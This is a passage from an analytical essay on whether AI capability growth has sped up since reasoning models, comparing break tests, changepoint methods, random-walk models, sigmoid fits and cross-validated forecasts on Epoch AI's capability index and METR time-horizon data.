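### What BIC should charge for a date

A break date that the computer chooses is a parameter, so it must be counted in BIC's penalty. Epoch AI counted it among its hinge's four parameters. If the date had been left out of the count, the hinge's BIC would have dropped from 47.0 to 44.2, lower than that of any other fit to those models in the earlier table.

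Counting the break date as one parameter may still penalize it too little. The penalty in BIC assumes that the fit changes smoothly as a parameter changes. When the fit allows a jump, moving the date changes nothing until the date passes a model, and then the sum of squared residuals changes suddenly. Every such date gives the fit another chance to match the noise. For 17 models, the penalty for one extra coefficient and one date together is 5.7. In the limiting case behind Andrews's table, a search for a jump in a flat series without breaks improves the fit by more than that penalty about one time in five, by chance alone.

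A sensible check is to count the break date as two parameters instead of one and see whether the conclusion holds. Epoch AI's hinge model beats the single line by 3.4 on BIC, but by only 0.6 when the date counts as two parameters. To measure directly how often BIC finds a break that isn't there, one could simulate straight trends with the same release dates and run the whole search on each.

### Which algorithms look for which change

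Statisticians have also written general programs, called changepoint algorithms, that estimate both the number of breaks and their dates. Each is designed to detect a particular kind of change and models any series as if it changed only in that way.

| Method | What changes at a break | Can the line jump? |
|---|---|---|
| PELT, in its common form | The average level | Yes, but it is flat between jumps |
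| Muggeo's segmented regression | The slope | No |
| CPOP | The slope | No |
| Bai and Perron's method | Any coefficient the analyst chooses | Yes |
| Narrowest-over-threshold | The level, the slope or both, depending on the version | In some versions |
| Bayesian models | Whatever the analyst includes | If the analyst includes it |

PELT is a fast and popular method for finding changes in an average, but it fits a rising trend with a series of flat steps. Suppose scores rise steadily by 20 points over two years. A single flat line has a root-mean-square error of 5.8 points, while four flat steps have an error of only 1.4. PELT would therefore wrongly report three jumps of 5 points each.

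Subtracting the old trend first doesn't fully solve this, because after a slope change the remaining data form a ramp, which PELT again splits into steps. Analysing the gains from one model to the next instead turns a slope change into a change in the average gain. But a jump then affects only one gain, so it looks like an outlier, and each gain contains the measurement errors of two scores.

Muggeo's method, available in the R package *segmented*, estimates the date of a bend, starting from a guess. It fits a line that can both bend and jump at that date, then uses the size of the jump to calculate a better date. It repeats this until the jump is close to zero, so a real jump in the data changes the estimated date and slopes instead. Epoch AI used this package in April 2026 for the candidate trend that had one break at an unknown date. Its only candidate that allowed a jump used the split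 between reasoning and non-reasoning models as the break.

CPOP fits a chain of connected straight lines. It adds a fixed penalty for each bend to the sum of squared residuals and finds the chain with the lowest total (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017, *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty*). This is harder than finding changes in an average, where the segments can be fitted separately. Because the lines must meet, the best fit to the early data depends on where the next line starts. CPOP therefore records the lowest total for every height at which the lines could join (*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, 2026).

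The penalty for each bend is fixed, whatever the bend's size. Trend filtering, a related method, instead makes the penalty proportional to the size, so one large bend incurs the same penalty as several small ones that add up to it. Maidstone and colleagues found that the fixed penalty located breaks more reliably. The later R package described in *cpop* (2022) can also give uncertain scores less weight, which would help with the oldest AI models.

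The narrowest-over-threshold method tests many randomly chosen stretches of data for a break. It keeps the shortest stretch that passes the test's threshold, since a short stretch is unlikely to contain a second break that would interfere with detecting the first. One version fits separate lines before and after the break that need not meet, so it can find a jump and a slope change together. But with 17 models, the short stretches contain only a few points each.

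In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst assigns prior probabilities to jumps, slope changes and their possible dates, then updates them with the data. Usefully, this can spread probability over many dates instead of selecting one. With so few AI models, however, the results may depend a lot on the priors.

### If progress is a random walk

All these tests assume that scores scatter around a line and that an unusually good model has no effect on later ones. Progress might not work like that. If developers build each model on the last, a lucky discovery raises every later score. The simplest version is a random walk with drift:

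new score = previous score + drift + surprise

If scores follow a random walk with drift, every surprise permanently shifts their level. A jump is just a large surprise, and the rate of progress changes only if the drift, meaning the average change per year, changes. After a good year, the best forecast for the next year is the latest score plus the usual drift. A score far above the old trend line is therefore no evidence that progress has become faster.

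A random walk drifts away from any straight line for long periods, so a test that assumes independent errors can easily find false breaks in it. Conversely, a steady trend with one real break can look like a random walk. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish the two among the three main advances in the field over the previous fifteen years.

In a random walk, only the first and last scores of a period matter for estimating the drift, because the scores between them cancel out. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 464 days, or 3.0 points a year. It then rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year.

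The uncertainty depends on σ, the standard deviation of one year's total surprise. Over T years, a random walk typically strays from its best-fitting line by σ × √(T/15). The reasoning models are about 1 point from their line over 1.74 years, so σ is roughly 3 points, or less if some of the scatter is measurement error. The change in drift is then still significant, at 11.9 points a year with a standard error of 3.5.

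Without GPT-4, the earlier period lasts only 16 weeks. The change in drift falls to about 3 points a year, and its standard error rises to about 6. In the random walk, as in the regressions, the case for a faster rate after September 2024 therefore depends on how we treat GPT-4.

Seen this way, o1-mini's arrival looks less unusual. It came out 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 6.6 points higher. A drift of 14.9 points a year would have added 3.4 points in that time. The remaining 3.2 points are a little over twice the typical deviation from the drift over a period of that length.

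### The test by Perron and Yabu

Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu designed a test for analysts who don't know whether the noise in their data is independent errors or a random walk. It first estimates α, the fraction of each error that carries over to the next observation, and sets the estimate to exactly 1 if it is close to 1. It then subtracts α times the previous value from each value and checks the results for a break. If α is 0, the errors are independent and this is ordinary regression on the scores. If α is 1, the series is a random walk and this is regression on the gains. When the break date is unknown, the test combines the results from all the candidate dates, and almost the same threshold works for both kinds of noise.

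The noise also affects how to date the break. When the effects of random shocks fade over time, the usual method is to choose the date that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, study how to estimate the date when it is not known whether those effects fade.

The first step of the Perron–Yabu test, estimating α, is unreliable with only about 20 AI models. If the true α is 0.5, an estimate from 20 points has a standard error of about 0.2, and if the true α is 1, the estimate tends to be much too low. The test also assumes evenly spaced data, but the record-setting models are not evenly spaced. In a random walk, a slope change affects every later gain but a jump affects only one, so more data can't make the size of the jump much clearer.

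About 20 data points are enough to reject a single line if the change is large, and to compare two or three shapes if the date is chosen beforehand. They are not enough to determine whether surprises are permanent, and a search for several breaks will mostly find quirks of individual models.

### How precisely the scores can date a break

A search always returns a date, even when many others fit nearly as well. Hansen recommends plotting the sum of squared residuals against the candidate date. The data locate the break well if the curve has a sharp V rather than a flat bottom.

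For a simple jump in an average, Bai's formula gives a 90% interval of 7.7 × (noise / jump)² observations on either side of the best estimate of the break date, where the noise is the standard deviation of the errors. If the jump is twice the size of the noise, the interval is about two observations each way. If the two are equal, the interval is nearly eight each way, which would cover almost the whole AI series.

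Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argued that Bai's intervals are too narrow for small and moderate breaks. They proposed testing each possible break date separately and forming the interval from the dates that aren't rejected. In Hansen's GDP example, Bai's 90% interval runs from 1979 to 1982. The Elliott–Müller interval runs from 1981 to 2011 and doesn't include the best estimate, the last quarter of 1980. Hansen suggests calculating both intervals, although he isn't sure whether the wider ones are too wide.

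A bend is harder to date than a jump of the same eventual size, because the old and new trend lines are close together near the bend. If the bend adds 7 points a year to the slope, moving it by three months changes the fitted scores by at most 1.75 points.

An independent analyst fitted a hinge to the logarithm of METR's time horizons for record-setting models, and it had a better BIC than a single line. The analyst then refitted the hinge several thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models. The median break date was late April 2024, the 5th percentile was around the start of 2023, and the 95th was around 11 May 2024.

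The range extends almost sixteen months before the median but less than three weeks after it. It is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval because each reduced series keeps four-fifths of the original models. For an estimate such as a mean, the spread after deleting a fifth of the data is about half the sampling error. That ratio can't be relied on for a break date, so doubling the range wouldn't give a proper interval.

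Epoch AI fitted its own hinge to METR's measure and put the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. That is more than five months later than the independent analyst's median and well outside the analyst's range. On the ECI, Epoch AI's best date was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The analyst's median and Epoch AI's ECI date both fall in April, but this is weak evidence that progress sped up that month, because Epoch AI's fit to METR's measure put the break in October.

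Bayesian analyses of the METR data are also inconclusive. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares several trend shapes and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. In a reply, Korenblit added a line with one bend, estimated to fall in early 2024, after which the slope was more than seven times as steep. A comparison based on predictive accuracy gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest, but Korenblit notes that the two fit almost equally well.

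### Doubling times that shrink with the window

METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) among others, reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026, METR gave three figures:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Doublings per year | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | None given (162 to 223 days on the original tasks) |
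| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 107 to 161 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | None given |

The three windows overlap, and all of them include the models since 2024, so the middle columns don't by themselves show that progress keeps getting faster. The first window also uses results from the original tasks for models before 2023. The choice of tasks affects the last figure too, since the doubling time for the period from 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks.

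A single jump can produce the same pattern. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months throughout, apart from one fourfold jump a year before the end of the data. A line fitted to the last seven years of evenly spaced models gives a doubling time of 165 days. The last three years give 126 days, and the last year and a half gives 97. The estimates fall even though the underlying rate is constant, because a shorter window spreads the same jump over less time.

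METR's data show no such jump at the first reasoning models. On the original tasks, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet twelve weeks earlier. A slow stretch just before the window starts is more likely to distort the result. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, while Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4 Turbo in April had horizons of 6.4 and 6.6 minutes. A window that starts in January 2024 leaves out the gains before the slow stretch and begins near its low point, so it would show fast growth even if progress had only returned to its usual path.

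## Letting rival trend lines forecast later models

The tests so far judge a trend line by the same scores used to draw it. An analyst can also set aside the later scores, draw the line from the earlier ones, and check how well it forecasts the rest. This test is harder to pass because the later scores have new noise, so a curve that follows the noise in the earlier scores will forecast worse. A curve with 18 parameters could pass exactly through all 18 record-setting models and still give an absurd forecast for the next one. Forecast errors directly measure the harm from extra parameters, which BIC estimates with a formula.

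### Fit, forecast, add a model and repeat

Hiding a random part of the data and predicting it is a good test when the data have no order in time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this with METR's results, dividing them into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. This would be too easy a test for a trend, because the August score is easy to guess from the June and October scores.

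Expanding-window cross-validation hides only what came later:

1. Put the models in order of release and take the first few.
2. Fit every candidate shape to those models alone.
3. Extend each fitted shape over the next six months, and compare it with the scores of the models that came out in that time.
4. Add the next model to the fit and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no later scores remain.
5. Average the errors for each shape. Analysts usually take the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss.

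The table shows three of these rounds for three shapes. It uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for the record-setting models, plus GPT-3.5 at 118.6. Each entry is the RMSE, in ECI points, of the forecasts for records set in the following six months.

| Last model in the fit | One line | Quadratic | Separate line for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
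| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The single line forecast scores that were too low for every model, and the quadratic forecast scores that were too high. Because the quadratic has no jump, it can match the scores of late 2024 only by bending upwards, and it keeps bending upwards afterwards. In the August 2025 round, the quadratic's slope had reached 21 points a year, while the record scores that followed rose by about 15 points a year.

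The separate line for reasoning models had the smallest error each time, but it had an unfair advantage. Someone forecasting in April 2025 might not have thought to give those models their own line. Cross-validation keeps the later scores out of the fit, but the person choosing the shapes of the trend lines can still see them. The rounds also share models (GPT-5 Pro counts in the first two, for example), so three wins are weaker evidence than they would be from three separate tests.

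### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI used this method on four measures of capability:

| Measure | What it contains | First fit uses data up to |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | The standard index, plus GPT-3.5 | June 2024 |
| Time horizon | The logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | January 2024 |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and the MathArena results | September 2024 |
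| WeirdML V2 index | Scores for single attempts at machine-learning coding tasks | January 2025 |

Epoch AI built the last two indices itself, using the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI. For WeirdML V2, it first corrected for lucky guesses and for questions where a perfect score is impossible.

It then fitted eight candidate curves to each measure, listed here roughly from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

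| Candidate | Equation | What the slope does |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest | Can differ between the groups, with a jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | Can change once, without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
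| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

In each round, Epoch AI calculated the RMSE for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as its main horizon in advance, because a shorter horizon would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave few rounds. It repeated this for each of its four ways of preparing the data. For the versions with one point per model, it also calculated the errors day by day, so that months with many releases would not dominate the average.

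On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best. There was a jump between the two lines, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single line forecast best, so that measure showed no acceleration.

Epoch AI then checked how easily the ranking could change. It removed each model in turn and compared the curves again. For daily data, it instead removed a continuous block containing a tenth of the points. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a "best-performing" set. With 20 models or fewer, one removal is at least 5% of the trials, so a curve could join the set because of a single model. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and doesn't treat the set as a confidence interval.

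### Why several curves stayed close

For each measure, several curves that bend upwards also forecast well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. One reason is that the forecasts extend only six months ahead. In the earlier example, a trend that rises by a constant 14 points a year and one whose rate starts at 14 and grows by 50% a year were less than 1 point apart after six months. The best forecasts in the table above missed by more than that, between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Forecasts for a year or more ahead would separate the curves better, but the reasoning models cover very few periods of that length, and those periods overlap.

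The list of candidates also limits what the study can show about compounding. The reasoning split allows a jump between two straight lines, while the five curved candidates let the slope keep rising but have no jump. If the scores contain a jump, the split has an advantage whether or not progress compounds afterwards. A fairer test for compounding would include the jump in both candidates and compare a straight line with a curve among the reasoning models alone. That test would probably have been inconclusive, because there were only 11 record-setting reasoning models by April 2026.

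A similar problem affects METR's measure over longer periods. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off all fit the logarithm of the horizons equally well but gave very different forecasts. The 95% interval for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years of human work ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic.

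### Mostly mathematics and programming

Agreement among three of the four measures is limited confirmation, because the three cover many of the same models and mostly test mathematics and programming. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that a computer can't easily check.

WeirdML V2 is also a programming test with automatic scoring, but it showed no acceleration, which suggests that easy checking alone is not enough to cause one. If Epoch AI is right that the test's restricted conditions explain this, the gains depend on how a model is allowed to work as well as on the subject.

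WeirdML V2 has so few scores from before reasoning models that a single trend line can forecast later models better than two lines just because there is too little data to estimate the earlier slope reliably. To show that the rate of progress on WeirdML V2 stayed constant, an analyst would need an interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one that excluded a doubling.

METR's measure also has a weakness. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted success on held-out data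 better than METR's method did.

Between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, the best models crossed that easy stretch, so some of the acceleration on METR's chart around 2024 could come from the scale. If the scale explained all of it, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes, but it did not. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### The forecast for September 2026

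Models released after a forecast give the cleanest test, because no one can choose the trend line's shape to fit them. Epoch AI downloaded its scores on 1 September 2026 and fitted a straight line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, the latest from June. It then refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and added the usual scatter of models around each line to get a 90% interval for the next record. For 3 September, the line was at 165.3 and the interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8.

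OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167. The forecast was 1.7 points too low, but the score was well inside the forecast's interval. The table compares the forecast with what other paths would have predicted for the same date, using an old rate of 6 points a year.

| Path | Score on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-reasoning line, extended | 145 |
| One-time gain in September 2024, then the old rate | 149 |
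| Old rate from GPT-5 (August 2025) | 156 |
| Old rate from GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 159 |
| Old rate from Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 164 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models | 165 |
| Quadratic through all records since 2022 | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra's actual score | 167 |

If progress had returned to the old rate in 2024 or 2025, the best score would have been at least 8 points lower. A return in June 2026 fits the scores much better. After 86 days, the scores forecast by the old and new rates differ by less than 2 points, and the uncertainty in a single score is often larger than that.

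The forecast was also easier to get right than its interval suggests. A new record had to beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, which was already above the lower end of the interval. So, apart from small revisions to the scale, the next record could fall outside the interval only if it was above 170.8. A long wait without a new record would never have counted as a miss.

Older forecasts are a harder test. A line fitted to the reasoning models up to December 2025 would have predicted a best score of 163.8 on 3 September 2026, 3.2 points too low. A quadratic fitted to all the records up to December would have predicted 171.5, 4.5 points too high. The actual score fell between the constant-rate forecast and the rising-rate forecast, a little closer to the constant-rate one.

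If progress is compounding, the slope of the line should climb as it is refitted with new models. The slope for reasoning models was 15.6 points a year with data up to April 2025, 14.0 up to August, 13.1 up to December and 14.2 up to June 2026. Adding GPT-6 Astra raises it to about 14.5. The slope has risen since December, but it is still below its first value, which came from only four models. So far, this looks more like noise around a constant rate than steady compounding.

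Epoch AI's straight line forecasts a best score of 169.9 on 31 December 2026, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.3. The quadratic refitted to the records up to June forecasts 176.2, so even a score that matched it exactly would be just inside the straight line's interval. If progress returned to the old rate right after GPT-6 Astra, the best score would be about 169, less than 1 point below the straight line. The year-end score could therefore make strong compounding less likely, but it could not rule out a recent slowdown.

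Bettors on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* made forecasts without fitting a line. In a copy from March 2026, the most likely range was 170 to 175, with a 29% chance, and the median was about 172, roughly 2 points above the line. Bettors gave only a 17% chance that the highest score would be below 165, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored above that range.

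### A model in which progress levels off

None of Epoch AI's eight candidate trend lines levels off. The five curved ones can only bend upwards, so the study could not test whether progress was approaching a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a ceiling is plausible. They used 15 record-setting models from METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

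Ge and colleagues first fitted a single sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway up. METR had reported that its own sigmoid fit put this point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

They then split each model's horizon h into two parts:

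h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the base model's ability without reasoning, and R is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both follow sigmoids from 0 to 1 over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ scale them. The parts multiply because better reasoning adds more to a better base model.

On a log scale, reasoning adds ln(1 + γ₂R), which rises from zero and levels off at ln(1 + γ₂), so it matches the earlier shape for a temporary speed-up. But here the base model also levels off, so the final slope is zero instead of the old slope.

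In the fitted version, the sigmoid for the base model reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Each can at most double after that point, so the horizon would grow less than fourfold after June 2026 unless developers found another source of gains. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

Ge and colleagues present this as an alternative, but also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their broader argument is the earlier idea that a trend can consist of one-time gains, and they warn that these gains may stop coming. A conference version of the paper, *Position*, also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

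### How much the sigmoid fit can show

The single sigmoid fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The curve with base and reasoning parts had an error of 204. But these errors only measure how well the curves fit known results, because Ge and colleagues fitted them to every AI model and held none back for testing. They acknowledge this, and also that their curves have more parameters than the exponential.

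They also measured the errors in minutes rather than in logarithms, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on those tasks, so a 10% error adds about 190 to the total of squared errors. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so an estimate of double that adds only 25. A curve can therefore score very well on this measure while missing most of the earlier trend.

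Another result in the paper shows that these numbers are barely comparable. Ge and colleagues also fitted a version in which both parts grow exponentially, and its error was 2,875. That version includes METR's simple exponential as a special case (set γ₂ to zero), so under the same fitting rule its error could not have exceeded 340. The error was higher because they chose the parameters to match successes and failures on individual tasks, while METR's line minimises errors in the logged horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

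The ceiling is also very hard to estimate before growth slows. Suppose an exponential with no ceiling has reached 100 minutes. A sigmoid with the same early growth would be at 99 minutes if its ceiling were 10,000 minutes, and at 91 if its ceiling were 1,000. METR has put the usual error in its horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could tell these three curves apart. When the exponential reaches 1,000 minutes, the two sigmoids would be at 909 and 500, and only the lower ceiling would be starting to become detectable.

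The paper's theory also does not easily explain the acceleration. Its proof uses a simplified model that multiplies plain sigmoids. On a log chart, the slope of such a product can only fall, because each sigmoid's growth rate falls as it approaches its ceiling, yet METR's doubling time has become shorter since 2023. The fitted model can produce an acceleration for a while, because reasoning starts in it as an addition to a base model that already works.

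### Replies and later measurements

The single sigmoid failed almost at once. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection date with a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above 280 minutes. Five days after the release of the last model in the paper's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, but the interval started at 109 minutes, so that measurement alone did not refute the curve. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on that chart.

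The two-part model is harder to judge because it forecast continued growth until mid-2026. Both its forecasts and those of METR's exponential were too low before then. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 138 minutes would have put the horizon at about 6 hours in June 2026. The newer tasks account for some of the gap between the forecasts and the measured horizons, since they raised GPT-5's own horizon by 55%, but starting from that higher value still gives less than 10 hours.

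METR's chart for those tasks ended in May 2026, before the forecast plateau could begin, so it can't directly test that part of the forecast. Other measures show no sign of a plateau. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.5 points more on the ECI than Claude Fable 5 had three months earlier, and METR still reported rapid improvement in its November update, which used longer tasks. If horizons have kept rising with the ECI as they did in the past, the plateau did not arrive in the summer of 2026. A later one remains possible, since the forecasting model allowed for some further growth and its dates were uncertain.

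Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that every exponential trend eventually flattens, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, but that this doesn't tell a forecaster when. According to a summary by Random Chaos, the post recommends predicting the bend only when one understands the process behind the growth, and otherwise assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. For a seven-year-old trend, this rule gives a 22% chance (2/9) of an end within two years.

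The result depends on which trend the rule is applied to. The era of scaling up language models is roughly seven years old, but the faster rate on the ECI is only about two years old, so the same rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within the next two years. Someone could therefore expect AI progress to continue for a long time and still be quite unsure whether it will continue at 14 points a year.

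## Measuring the jump by comparing models with and without reasoning

The fits to the 18 record-setting models gave a jump of 8.1 points with GPT-4 in the data and 4.7 without it. Both figures depend on extending a line that ends in June to guess what the best models would have scored on 12 September 2024 if nobody had built reasoning models. But developers kept releasing models without reasoning until early 2025, so we can check what those models scored.

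Models without reasoning serve as a comparison group. If one region bans indoor smoking and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can use the neighbour's hospital records to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Anything that affects both regions, such as a mild winter, cancels out. In AI, better chips and better data raise the scores of both groups, so the gap between the groups is a better measure of reasoning's effect than the rise in scores over time. Researchers can also test one model twice, with reasoning on and off.

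### Two trend lines on the same day

Epoch AI fits its non-reasoning line to ten models, each of which beat every earlier non-reasoning model. Five of them came out after the first reasoning models, and the last was GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On 12 September 2024, the non-reasoning line is at 132.6 points and the reasoning line is at 137.3, so the jump is 4.7 points.

The table shows what happens to the jump when the no-reasoning score for that day comes from other sets of models.

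| Models behind the no-reasoning line | Its score on 12 September 2024 | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Five record-setters before that date | 129.2 | 8.1 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 132.6 | 4.7 |
| All ten non-reasoning models | 132.6 | 4.7 |
| All ten without GPT-4 | 132.4 | 4.9 |
| Only the five released after that date | 132.7 | 4.6 |

Four of the five estimates are within 0.3 points of each other. The fifth extrapolates a trend line that GPT-4 makes nearly flat, and later models show that the line was too low. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released twelve days after the first reasoning models, scored 132.7, but the line predicts 129.3. GPT-4 hardly affects the estimate when the line is fitted to models from before and after that date, because the estimate no longer requires extrapolation.

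We can also measure the jump without using the lines. Between 12 September 2024 and 27 February 2025, the best reasoning model led the best non-reasoning model by an average of 5.0 points, although the daily lead ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 points.

The 4.7-point estimate has a standard error of about 1 point, based on the scatter of the models around the two lines, so roughly 3 to 7 points is plausible. This range doesn't account for errors that all the reasoning models share, such as a mix of benchmarks that suits them.

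A quoted jump therefore means little without its date and the path it assumes for models without reasoning. The date matters because Epoch AI's two lines have different slopes, so the gap between them grew from 4.7 points in September 2024 to 8.3 points by the end of February 2025. Quoting the later figure as the jump would count five months of faster progress as part of it.

### The same model with and without reasoning

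Some developers have released a model in two versions, one of which reasons. Epoch AI's table has scores for several pairs that appear to share a base model:

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Days between releases | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview | 37 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 41 | 1.0 |
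| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 117 | 5.5 |

The median gain is about 6 points. The Qwen pair is the cleanest comparison because Alibaba released both versions on the same day, so ordinary progress didn't contribute to the gain. In the four months between the two Claude models, ordinary progress at 6 to 11 points a year would have added 2 to 4 points, so reasoning may account for only about 4 or 5 points of the 7.5-point gain. The Gemini pair is an outlier, but its scores are very uncertain (the interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash is more than 12 points wide).

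Only a few of the models in these pairs also appear in the frontier lines, and the two methods give similar results. A first gain of about 5 or 6 points seems a better estimate than 8.

### The gain in terms of training compute

Epoch AI has also expressed the gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a non-reasoning model's training compute would have to grow to match its reasoning counterpart. The calculation has four steps:

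1. Take a family of models with known training compute, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates compute to the score on one benchmark.
2. Choose a reasoning model and the non-reasoning model it was probably built on.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the compute that went into training the non-reasoning model.

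On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1 scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Epoch AI repeated this comparison for o1-preview, o1 and o3 against GPT-4o, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times the baseline model's compute, with a central estimate of 10 times.

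The pairs are partly guesswork. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Anthropic has said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its long reasoning is an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pre-training methods also improved over the years the curve covers, so some of the rise attributed to compute came from better methods. Epoch AI warns that this could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

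The choice of benchmarks probably skews the measured jump in the other direction, because reasoning helps most with mathematics and science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI compared pairs on all the benchmarks it tracks, about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were only slightly better than other models at guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction.

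### Training or longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, its mode for long reasoning, so its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be roughly divided between training and longer reasoning. The gain without extended thinking comes from training, and turning extended thinking on adds the effect of longer reasoning. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, each would account for a gain of roughly 3.2 times if the total were tenfold.

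This split credits too much to training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. To correct for this, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths, read off its score at the length Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses, and attributed only the improvement at that length to training.

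| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction describes what users pay for well, but it explains the causes of the improvement less well, because the same training taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 times as many tokens would presumably not have produced the same improvement. The figures also come from only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways.

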